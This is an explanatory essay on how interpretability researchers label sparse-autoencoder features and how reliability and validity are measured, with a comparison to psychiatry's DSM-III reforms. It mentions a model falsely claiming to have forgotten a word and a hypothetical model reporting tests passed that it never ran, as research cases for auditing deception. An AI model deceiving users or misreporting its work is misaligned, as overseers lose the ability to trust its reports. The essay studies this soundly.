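# Inter-rater reliability and the validity of categories in interpretability research

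## How features get labels, and what reliability and validity mean

Interpretability is AI research into what happens inside neural networks. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of computation before it produces the next word. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Nobody designs them, and people can understand almost nothing by looking at them directly. Researchers have learned to break activations into smaller units, called features, and to label each one with a short description, such as "errors in code" or "secrecy". AI developers have begun to use these labels when they audit models for dangerous or deceptive behaviour.

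How far a feature's label can be trusted depends on its reliability and validity, two properties that psychologists distinguished long before language models existed. Labelling is reliable to the extent that different people, or the same person on different occasions, give a feature the same label. It is valid to the extent that the label is true of the feature.

### What a feature is

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour). Researchers now usually mean a dictionary entry.

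Early work on neurons ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions. It therefore represents each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. On this view, a single neuron takes part in many concepts and shouldn't be expected to have one meaning.

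Sparse autoencoders are a way of finding the directions. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, an autoencoder is a network that learns to make its output identical to its input. The sparse kind does this with the activations of another model, under the restriction that only a few of its own units may be active at once. It works in two steps. An encoder reads the activations at one token (a word or piece of a word) and computes a strength for each of its many units, most of which come out at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

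x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, b is a constant, each d is one feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength on this token. Training penalises the gap between x̂ and the real activation. It also penalises the features' total strength, which pushes most f values to zero. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to 35 per cent that the features did not capture. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary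 were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

This procedure makes no reference to meaning. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active units, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges is only a proxy for the interpretability the researchers wanted. Training produces a dictionary of millions of numbered directions, which readers name afterwards.

### From active texts to a label

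To label a feature, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records where the feature is active, and reads the passages where it was most active. One feature in the million-feature dictionary was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It could have been a feature for Python or for typos, so the researchers tried other inputs. The feature was active on the same bug in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an ordinary English sentence. It was also active on a division by zero and on a function that received a nonsensical argument, so they labeled it "code error".

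A content label describes the inputs on which a feature is active. It can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers a lot of text on which the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

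*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the Claude study, objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples "gives a false sense of security", because the feature is mostly active at lower strengths, on material less closely related to the label. Templeton and colleagues had also noticed this, but argued that it matters most that the label fits the largest activations, because those have the most impact on what the model does. That is a reasonable defence if the label is meant to explain strong effects, but a weaker one if an auditor plans to treat every activation, however weak, as a sign that the thing named is present.

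People can't label 34 million features by hand, so most labels now come from language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started this line of work at OpenAI with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write an explanation of what a neuron responds to, and then had it score the explanation. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, a small older model, and called the explanations imperfect. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They gave their labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and had it write a short description. They put the cost at $200 per million features. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but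 failed on weaker ones, while labels written from the whole range of strengths covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

A second model, the scorer, then tests the label on passages that the labelling model has not seen. Three kinds of test are in common use:

- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole passages and decides, from the label alone, which of them activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads passages in which certain tokens carry marks, and judges whether the marks sit on the tokens where the feature is really active.
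- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts the feature's strength token by token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths.

The tests can give different results for the same label. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right tokens but not their context can do well on fuzzing and comparatively badly on detection.

### What a feature is active on and what it does

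All of these tests concern inputs, but a role label is a claim about what the feature does in the model's computation or behaviour.

Suppose a feature is active on text about lying, such as an account of a perjury trial, a novel with a con man in it, or an essay on white lies. "Lying" is a fair content label, but the feature may not be active when the model itself lies. If the model tells a user that an unsafe file is safe, the sentence is about a file and doesn't mention lying. Even if the feature is active while the model lies, it may not cause the lie. Templeton and colleagues warned readers about this on their opening page, where they distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying.

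*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a case in which a feature's label did not make its role obvious. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which its design does not allow, and it replied that it had. A feature that responds most strongly to texts about internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this untrue reply. When the researchers forced the feature to twice its maximum strength, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. The researchers concede that perhaps nobody would have predicted this feature's involvement. An auditor who searched only for labels containing "deception" could easily have missed it.

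Forcing a feature up or down is called steering, and it is the usual evidence for a role label. Steering supported this kind of label fairly well for the code error feature. When researchers forced the feature to three times its maximum, the model responded to a correct program with an error message. When they forced it strongly negative, the model responded to a faulty program with the output the program would have produced without the fault. Before these experiments, the researchers had claimed only that the feature was active in response to bugs.

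How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it influences the output. The researchers tested this on a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off the active features one at a time and measured how much each contributed to the answer, Sacramento. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. The feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked in the top five for influence but 70th for activity. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact numbers may not be typical, but one example is enough to show that the two rankings can differ.

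A feature's effect can also be easy to describe when its activity is not. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5. An automated pipeline would classify such a feature as uninterpretable. Across the features they tested, those whose labels predicted activity well tended slightly to have effects that were harder to describe.

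*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) turned the distinction into two tests. One evaluates a label as a claim about when a neuron is active, and the other evaluates it as a claim about what the neuron causes. The labels GPT-4 wrote for a version of GPT-2 did poorly on both tests, including those with the highest confidence.

Steering has its own weakness, because it shows only what a feature does when somebody forces it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample in which an edit to a model's activations changed the answer through a route that had been dormant until the edit. The opposite error is also possible. If a model has two routes to the same answer, removing a feature it uses may not change the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every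 feature description as a hypothesis. On that view, a content label and a role label are separate hypotheses, even when they use the same word.

### Reliability

A rater is any person or model that assigns a label, a diagnosis or a score. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same answer for the same case. Raters sometimes agree by chance, so the raw percentage of agreement can overstate reliability. Researchers therefore usually report a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or the intraclass correlation.

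Test-retest reliability is how far a measurement gives the same answer when someone repeats it at another time or on another sample. For a feature, the natural retest is to draw a new random set of passages from the same body of text and score the feature again. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran this retest, among others, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They tested whether the scores are consistent enough for it to make sense to ask if they capture interpretability. They did not address that second question.

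### Validity

Validity is how well a category or score captures what people say it captures. This is easy to check for a ruler but hard for a measure of intelligence, depression or deception, because nobody can observe those things directly and compare the measurement with them. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) named this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is the unobservable thing a test is supposed to measure, and construct validity is how well the test measures it. No single experiment can establish construct validity, so researchers combine several kinds of evidence, three of which come up repeatedly in work on features.

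Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Paulo and colleagues compared automated scores for 81 labels with human ratings of how well the labels fitted the texts. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have less in common. Two language models trained on much the same text may make the same errors, and their agreement would then be closer to a repeated measurement than to independent confirmation.

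Discriminant validity means that measures of things that should be unrelated do not correlate. According to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), tests of social intelligence have weak discriminant validity because their results correlate highly with those of mental alertness tests. A "deception" feature would have the same problem if it were just as active on surprise parties, poker and spy fiction.

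A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts a related outcome. In the standard design, which Cronbach and Meehl describe, an investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome (the criterion) for the same subjects, and computes the correlation. Predictive validity probably matters most for a safety audit, where the criterion would be whether the model deceives someone, established without reference to the feature.

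### The ceiling that reliability sets

Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of psychological measurement, connects the two ideas. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, set out its starting point. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score, T, is the average score we would get by repeating the measurement endlessly under identical conditions. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of the observed score, X. It is the share of the variation in observed scores that does not come from error.

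Error dilutes correlations. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true-score correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

*Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives an example of this formula in which an observed correlation of 0.50 between measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 implies a correlation of 0.67 between the true scores. Because no correlation can exceed 1, a measure's observed correlation with a criterion cannot be higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

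If a feature score has a reliability of 0.81 and the criterion has a perfect reliability of 1, the ceiling on their correlation is √(0.81 × 1) = 0.9. If the criterion is instead a human judgement with a reliability of 0.49, the ceiling drops to 0.63. The formula assumes that errors in the score and the criterion are independent. If the same language model produces both, its errors can be correlated, and the observed correlation may then exceed the ceiling without any gain in validity.

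A measure's validity can fall far below the ceiling set by its reliability. Smits and colleagues used answers from 242 patients to a depression questionnaire with an estimated reliability of 0.93, which would permit a correlation of up to 0.96 with a perfect criterion. Its actual correlation with a diagnosis from a clinical interview was 0.40. They then chose the best five of ten questions twice, once to maximise reliability and once to maximise the correlation with the diagnosis. The two sets had only one question in common, because very similar questions raise reliability, while for prediction each question should add something the others lack.

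A label can be perfectly reliable and have no validity. Any two raters who can read will apply the rule "label it deception if the text contains the word lie" identically, today and next year. But both will label "the ruins lie two miles to the north" as deception, and neither will label a transcript in which a model reports that all its tests passed when it never ran them. In a collection where no deceptive text contains the word, the raters will miss every case of deception while still agreeing on every text.

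### Why psychiatry is the comparison

Psychiatrists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they wrote explicit rules (operational criteria) for each diagnosis so that clinicians who saw the same patient would agree. Critics later objected that psychiatrists had come to treat categories that people agree on as if they were known diseases.

The comparison with psychiatry is limited because interpretability researchers can run experiments that psychiatrists can't run on patients. They can copy a network, run it again on exactly the same text, and switch off one feature while leaving the rest unchanged. Two raters who disagree about what a feature does can use such experiments to test their interpretations.

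## Two researchers rate 40 features: what agreement coefficients measure

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two people judge the same 40 features in several ways. The two agreed closely on one judgement and much less on another, so the study illustrates well what the usual agreement coefficients measure and when they are misleading.

The features came from sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, and an AI agent had written a three-part interpretation of each. The input interpretation is a content label. The output interpretation is a kind of role label, which lists the sort of words that become more likely when someone amplifies the feature. The functional interpretation describes how the two are connected.

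Liu and colleagues sort these connections into three types. An Equivalent feature promotes the same concept it is active on. For example, one feature is active on construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone". In a Shift, the two concepts differ but are linked in an understandable way, as when a feature active on tourism promotes "Malibu" and "Puglia". In a Break, the evidence supports no link. For example, one feature is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

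Both raters were among the paper's authors and had experience interpreting features. The 40 features came from different layers of the network and included both successful and unsuccessful interpretations. They also covered low, middle and high scores from the language model that had already judged the functional interpretations. While rating, neither rater saw that model's scores or the other rater's answers. For each feature, they gave ratings from 1 to 5 for the fit of the input interpretation, the fit of the output interpretation and the plausibility of the functional interpretation, then chose Equivalent, Shift or Break.

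On plausibility, the raters' marks were within one point of each other for 37 of the 40 features, and a coefficient called quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841. If a mark of 4 or more counts as a pass, they agreed on pass or fail for 37 features (kappa 0.826). They agreed on the type of connection for only 28 features (70 per cent, kappa 0.576). Unfortunately, Liu and colleagues report no agreement figures for the two fit ratings, which come closest to measuring whether a content label or a role label is right.

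### Agreement beyond chance

To work out how often two raters would agree by chance, suppose each hands out labels at random, but at their own usual rates. If the first rater uses label c for a share p₁(c) of the features and the second for a share p₂(c), both will pick c for a share p₁(c) × p₂(c). Adding this up over all the labels gives the agreement expected by chance:

chance agreement = p₁(Equivalent) × p₂(Equivalent) + p₁(Shift) × p₂(Shift) + p₁(Break) × p₂(Break)

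The most that raters can gain over chance is 1 minus this number. Cohen's kappa is the part of that possible gain that they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, but they both answer "pass" so often that chance alone would produce 82 agreements. Their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If both had answered "pass" every time, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

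The formula also runs backwards. Liu and colleagues' published figures imply a chance agreement of

(0.700 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) ≈ 0.29

This chance agreement is surprisingly low. If both raters had used the three labels at the same rates, it would be the sum of the three squared shares, which is smallest, at about 0.33, when each share is one third. So the raters must have used the labels at different rates.

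Liu and colleagues confirm that they used three labels and ordinary, unweighted kappa, but they do not publish how often each rater used each label. But with only 40 features, very few combinations of counts produce 28 agreements and a kappa of 0.576. In all of them, one rater chose the same label, A, in all 12 disagreements, and the other rater chose the same alternative in at least 11 of the 12. The first rater used A 19 or 20 times, and the second used it only 7 or 8 times.

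The two raters seem to have drawn one boundary in different places, whereas careless raters would disagree in all directions. We can't tell from the figures which boundary it is, but the one between Equivalent and Shift is plausible. Liu and colleagues count the construction feature as Equivalent but give Shift to a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes".

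Which categories the raters disagreed about matters for the paper's main finding about features, that 70.7 per cent of 215 well-interpreted features are not Equivalent. A language model helped classify the features, and the authors reviewed the classifications. If the raters disagreed about Equivalent and Shift, one of them would find over a quarter more of the 40 features to be Equivalent than the other, and the 70.7 per cent figure would depend heavily on whose boundary the paper used. Disagreement about Shift and Break would not affect that figure, because neither category is Equivalent. A three-by-three table of the raters' answers would show which categories they disagreed about.

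Forty features are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.38 to 0.78. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. The interval therefore runs from well below acceptable to almost strong, although Liu and colleagues call their raters' agreement on these labels "substantial".

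### Coefficients for other kinds of data

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That makes sense for Equivalent, Shift and Break, but not for marks out of five, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Weighted kappa gives each pair of marks a penalty and compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

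With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the gap, so a four-point gap is penalised sixteen times as heavily as a one-point gap. If one rater gives the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4 to ten features each, and the other always gives one point more, they never give the same mark. Their ordinary kappa is −0.23, but their quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.71. A constant difference like this probably doesn't explain the 0.841 in Liu and colleagues' study, because it would also have caused disagreement over the pass decisions.

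Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and different raters may judge different items. It uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each item and estimates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled label frequencies, which hides differences in their labeling habits. With Cohen's kappa, oddly, raters with different habits get more credit for their agreements because their chance agreement is lower. For Liu and colleagues' relation labels, pooling would lower kappa from 0.576 to about 0.55.

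Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. With a suitable distance measure, it can handle categories, ordered ratings or numbers. This flexibility makes it a popular default, but it becomes unstable when nearly all the items have the same label, because the expected disagreement is then so small that a few mismatches can sharply lower the coefficient.

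The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. In its simplest form it is the reliability ratio of classical test theory, true-score variance divided by total variance, so it depends on which features are in the sample. Suppose raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. If the features' true scores have a variance of 2, the ICC is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. If the same raters, with the same error variance, judge a more uniform set whose true scores have a variance of 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Some versions of the ICC ignore a constant difference between raters and others count it as error, so an "ICC" reported without its version is ambiguous.

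Weighted kappa and ordinary correlations also depend on how widely scores vary in the sample. Liu and colleagues deliberately included low, middle and high scorers among their 40 features, although 80 per cent of the 250 features they drew from had passed every test. This was sensible for checking the whole scale, but the raters' agreement on plausibility would probably be lower for a random sample.

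### Rare categories

The labels that interest a safety auditor, such as "deception", apply to very few features. Suppose two raters go through 1,000 features, each calls ten of them "deception", and five features are on both lists.

| | Second rater: deception | Second rater: other |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: deception | 5 | 5 |
| First rater: other | 5 | 985 |

The raters agree on 990 features, or 99 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so kappa is 0.0098 / 0.0198, or about 0.49. Half of the features each rater labelled "deception" did not get that label from the other, and of the 15 features that either rater flagged, ten were flagged by only one. If the two lists had no feature in common, the raters would still agree on 98 per cent of features, and only kappa, at −0.01, would show the problem.

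Real ratings follow this pattern too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and independently judged whether each text expressed a given concept. For "fiscal policy" they agreed 88 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.73. For the much rarer "commercial issues" they agreed 90 per cent of the time, but alpha was only 0.37. They caution that with so few positive cases, changing one label can greatly change alpha. A low coefficient for a rare category can therefore mean that the raters disagree about it or that the sample contains too few examples to tell. Researchers can address this by adding likely positives to the sample and publishing the counts.

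Rarity also makes ordinary mistakes matter more. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid crowd workers to check descriptions of neurons in image-recognition networks. Each worker saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that matched it. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported that workers had a 13 per cent error rate on deliberately easy concepts such as "lizard".

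This error rate is a problem when few images contain the concept. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a worker who makes random errors at this rate will correctly select about 9 of them and wrongly select about 129 others, so a selected image has only a 6 per cent chance of containing a lizard. The chance rises to 31 per cent if two workers independently select the same image, and to 75 per cent if three do. Oikarinen and colleagues combine ratings with this kind of calculation and use a model to choose the most informative images for people to see. Together these steps cut the cost of an evaluation by a factor of about 40. Even for the best description method, the average correlation between a description and its neuron's activity was only about 0.2.

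### Matching predictions and matching scores

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a new way to train sparse autoencoders, compared three human annotators with GPT-5-mini. The annotators read passages that activated a feature, summarised what it responded to, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Each annotator did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. On average, 97.3 per cent of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, but the correlation between human and GPT-5-mini scores was only 0.74, and for one annotator it was 0.63.

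The match rate compares individual predictions, while the correlation compares scores for whole features, where a score is the share of a feature's predictions that were right. Many predictions are easy, such as that a passage about mortgage lobbyists doesn't fit a feature for round shapes. Scores in the two dictionaries that Jin and colleagues sampled averaged about 92 per cent, which leaves little spread, and changing a single prediction moves a feature's score by almost seven points. About 12 mismatches per annotator were therefore enough to rearrange the ranking. The match rate is good evidence that the model can do the annotators' task. The correlation, which is considerably less reassuring, is more relevant to anyone who wants to know which features have the better labels.

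In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) had raters judge features without labels. Raters saw five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The human raters, who were the two authors, averaged 64 per cent over 105 features, and 78 per cent when the activating passages came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

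On a smaller set of 40 features, the two humans' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated at 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. These figures are rough because each human score came from only three to five trials. The scores also measure how easy a feature is to recognise, so they can correlate even if the raters have different ideas of what the feature is. One rater might spot the intruder because the other four passages mention weights, and another because those four contain numbers followed by a unit.

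### When two wordings count as the same label

Kappa requires a fixed list of categories, but most feature labels are free text. For one feature, the public website Neuronpedia has the label "trucks and related vehicles", while Liu and colleagues' agent wrote "trucks". For another, Neuronpedia has "isolation and individualism" and the agent has the word "alone". The two sources disagree on both features if only identical wording counts as agreement, but agree on both if a shared topic is enough. Because the reported reliability depends heavily on this rule, researchers should choose it before they see the labels.

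Researchers can avoid arguments about synonyms by comparing how readers apply the labels. They give each label to a reader who hasn't seen the other, ask the reader to mark the passages that should activate the feature, and compare the marks. "Trucks" and "trucks and related vehicles" would count as the same label to the extent that the readers mark the same passages. Some passages must be about buses and tractors, or the test won't cover the cases on which the labels differ.

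The rule also has to distinguish content labels from role labels. Liu and colleagues illustrate their approach with a feature that is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". If one rater calls it a cat feature and another calls it a cuteness feature, both may be right.

Chance agreement is harder to define without categories. A workable substitute is to pair each feature's label from one rater with the other rater's label for a different feature, chosen at random, and apply the same matching rule. If a third of these pairs count as matches, the rule is very loose, and raw agreement of 60 per cent would be unimpressive. If a language model decides which labels match, it becomes another rater, and its decisions also need checking.

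### Errors that raters share

The lizard calculation assumed that workers make their mistakes independently. Two raters who are each wrong 13 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question will agree on about 77 per cent of items if their errors are independent. If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on every item while each is still wrong 13 per cent of the time. None of the coefficients above can show whether raters agree because they know the right answer or because they make the same mistakes.

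Raters can come to share errors through training. Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussing difficult cases because any private understanding they reached would have been unavailable to the language models in the study. When they clarified the inclusion and exclusion rules for one poorly defined concept, human agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Psychiatrists chose much the same remedy. But another research group could write equally clear rules and reach different answers. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues in which tailored guidelines raised agreement but could make different groups' annotations diverge.

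Models from the same family are the most likely to share errors. Jin and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's scores against those of GPT-5 and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. This is reassuring about the choice between those two models, but the comparison can't reveal errors that both make. Liu and colleagues made a more demanding comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had both written and judged their interpretations, so they had GPT-5.6-Sol, from a different company, judge them again from the same evidence. The two models made the same pass decision for 87.1 per cent of the output interpretations and 80.4 per cent of the functional ones.

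In Paulo and Belrose's study, the scores of three models from different companies, QwQ 32b, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with human scores at only 0.78 to 0.84. The models might share errors, but the difference could also come from the number of trials. The human scores came from 10 to 20 trials per feature and the models' from 100, so the human scores contain more random error, which lowers their correlations with other scores.

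Nakamura and colleagues found that 13 language models disagreed most about the same texts that divided the human raters. They attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and instructions, and argue against automatically treating the human answer as correct. In their field, there is often no further fact that could settle a disagreement. Researchers can check a content label, however, by running the network and seeing whether the feature is active, regardless of what raters expected. No such measurement can determine whether a feature is a Shift or a Break. The best available check is to bring in raters who did not help invent the categories, but both raters in Liu and colleagues' study were co-authors of the paper.

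## How psychiatry raised agreement between clinicians

In the 1960s, mental hospitals in New York diagnosed far more schizophrenia, relative to mood disorders, than those in London did. Either the two cities had different patients or their psychiatrists meant different things by "schizophrenia". The US-UK Diagnostic Project, which ran from 1966 to 1971, tried to find out which.

The project's researchers diagnosed hospital patients themselves and compared their diagnoses with the hospitals'. Cooper and colleagues (1969) did this for consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English area hospital. The project's diagnoses differed less between the two groups of patients than the hospitals' diagnoses did, so the two countries were using the terms differently. The patients also differed in ways unrelated to terminology. In *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders*,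 Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1970) examined samples from public hospitals in both cities and traced the difference in diagnoses mainly to the hospital staffs.

A reliability study inside one hospital could easily have missed this. Two psychiatrists with the same training might agree about nearly every patient, even if psychiatrists in London and New York disagreed about what schizophrenia was.

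### Agreement before written criteria

Psychiatrists who worked in the same place disagreed too. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. The pairs gave the same specific diagnosis 54 per cent of the time, a higher rate than in comparable studies. When both psychiatrists felt certain, they agreed 81 per cent of the time.

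In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss (1974) put the results of six earlier studies on a common scale by recalculating them as kappas. According to *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (Kirk and Kutchins, 1994), the kappas for 18 diagnostic categories ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss called reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. They rated it no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest.

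Spitzer and Fleiss invented these grades because psychiatry had no convention yet for what counted as a good kappa. Kirk and Kutchins point out that the grades overlapped so much that a kappa of 0.6 could fall into any of them, and that Spitzer and Fleiss could just as well have stressed that psychiatrists agreed more often than expected by chance in every category. Still, the mean kappa was only 0.52, so many patients' diagnoses must have depended on which psychiatrist made them.

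Spitzer and Fleiss also argued that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". This is too strong, because a reliability of 0.52 would still permit a correlation of up to 0.72 with a perfect criterion. But the argument gave reformers a reason to work on agreement first. Spitzer was soon able to do so, because the American Psychiatric Association was then forming a task force to write the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and made him the chair.

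### Rules for counting symptoms

The second edition, DSM-II (1968), described each disorder in a short paragraph. Cooper and Blashfield note in *The Myth of Hempel and the DSM-III* that these descriptions might call a symptom "common" or "typical", or say that a condition had a "prolonged course". Clinicians had to decide for themselves how many typical symptoms were enough for a diagnosis and how long counted as prolonged.

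Two clinicians may disagree on a diagnosis because the patient's condition has changed between their visits, because they have different information, or because they notice different things. They may also agree on all the facts but apply different rules for turning those facts into a diagnosis. Robert Spitzer, Jean Endicott and Eli Robins called this last source criterion variance, and argued in 1975 that it was the largest source of disagreement. A committee could also do more about it than about the others, because the committee could write the rules.

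Psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis had already written diagnostic criteria. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler et al., 2010) describes how they formed a discussion group in 1967 at the urging of John Feighner, then a trainee. At the time, psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry, and few of the field's leaders took much interest in diagnosis. The group published its criteria in 1972, with Feighner as first author. The criteria covered 15 disorders that the group believed research had validated, as Spitzer recalled in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* (1989).

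The form of the rules probably came from general medicine. Cooper and Blashfield trace it to Mandel Cohen, a Harvard psychiatrist who had worked on rheumatic heart disease, which physicians already diagnosed by explicit rules. In a 1950 study of an anxiety condition, Cohen's team required patients to have breathing trouble plus symptoms from two of three groups: palpitation or chest pain; nervousness, dizziness or faintness; and fatigue or limited activity.

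Spitzer and Endicott then worked with Robins to turn the Feighner criteria into the Research Diagnostic Criteria, which became the model for DSM-III (1980). Its operational criteria for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting and relatively mild depression, are typical. The patient must have a prominent depressed mood or a marked loss of interest in nearly all usual activities, plus at least three of 13 listed symptoms, such as insomnia, chronic tiredness, pessimism and tearfulness. The condition must have lasted two years, with no break longer than a few months. Psychotic features such as delusions or hallucinations rule out the diagnosis, as do symptoms severe enough for major depression.

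Suppose a patient has had low mood, insomnia, tiredness and pessimism for 18 months. Under DSM-II, one clinician might have diagnosed a prolonged depression and another might not. Under DSM-III, both must wait another six months before making that diagnosis, and neither can make it at all if the patient starts to hear voices. The clinicians can still disagree about the facts, such as whether the tiredness is chronic or the low mood is prominent, but once they agree on the facts, the rules determine whether the diagnosis applies.

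The same researchers also wrote scripts for diagnostic interviews so that clinicians would ask the same questions. The scripts addressed differences in the information clinicians gathered, which written criteria alone do not address.

### The DSM-III field trials

The task force tested the new manual by inviting clinicians across the United States to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. In some pairs, both clinicians attended the same interview; in others, each clinician interviewed the patient separately.

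DSM-III rated patients on several scales, called axes. Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979) reported agreement on the two diagnostic axes for the 281 adult patients in the first phase of the DSM-III field trials. In a companion paper, Spitzer and Forman (1979) reported agreement on two more axes.

| What clinicians rated | Joint interviews | Separate interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Main psychiatric diagnoses (axis I) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
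| Personality and specific developmental disorders (axis II) | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Severity of recent stresses (axis IV) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Best level of functioning in the past year (axis V) | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Spitzer, Forman and Nee concluded that reliability was generally higher than before. They listed several changes that might have contributed, including the new criteria, fuller descriptions of the disorders and the separation of personality disorders from other diagnoses. The trial could not separate the effects of these changes because the manual introduced them all at once.

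### Why two raters at one interview agree more

On all four axes, clinicians agreed more when they attended the same interview. Patients tell different interviewers different things, and interviewers ask different questions. If a patient mentions hearing voices to one clinician but not to the other, the two will disagree even if they apply the criteria identically. At a joint interview, both clinicians hear the same answers. The observing clinician may also guess the interviewer's diagnosis from the questions, since an interviewer who starts asking how long the voices have lasted has probably begun to suspect schizophrenia.

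The effect is easy to write down. Let T be the variance that comes from stable differences between patients, I the variance from what happens to come out in a particular interview, and R the variance from each clinician's own judgement. Then

agreement in joint interviews = (T + I) / (T + I + R)

agreement in separate interviews = T / (T + I + R)

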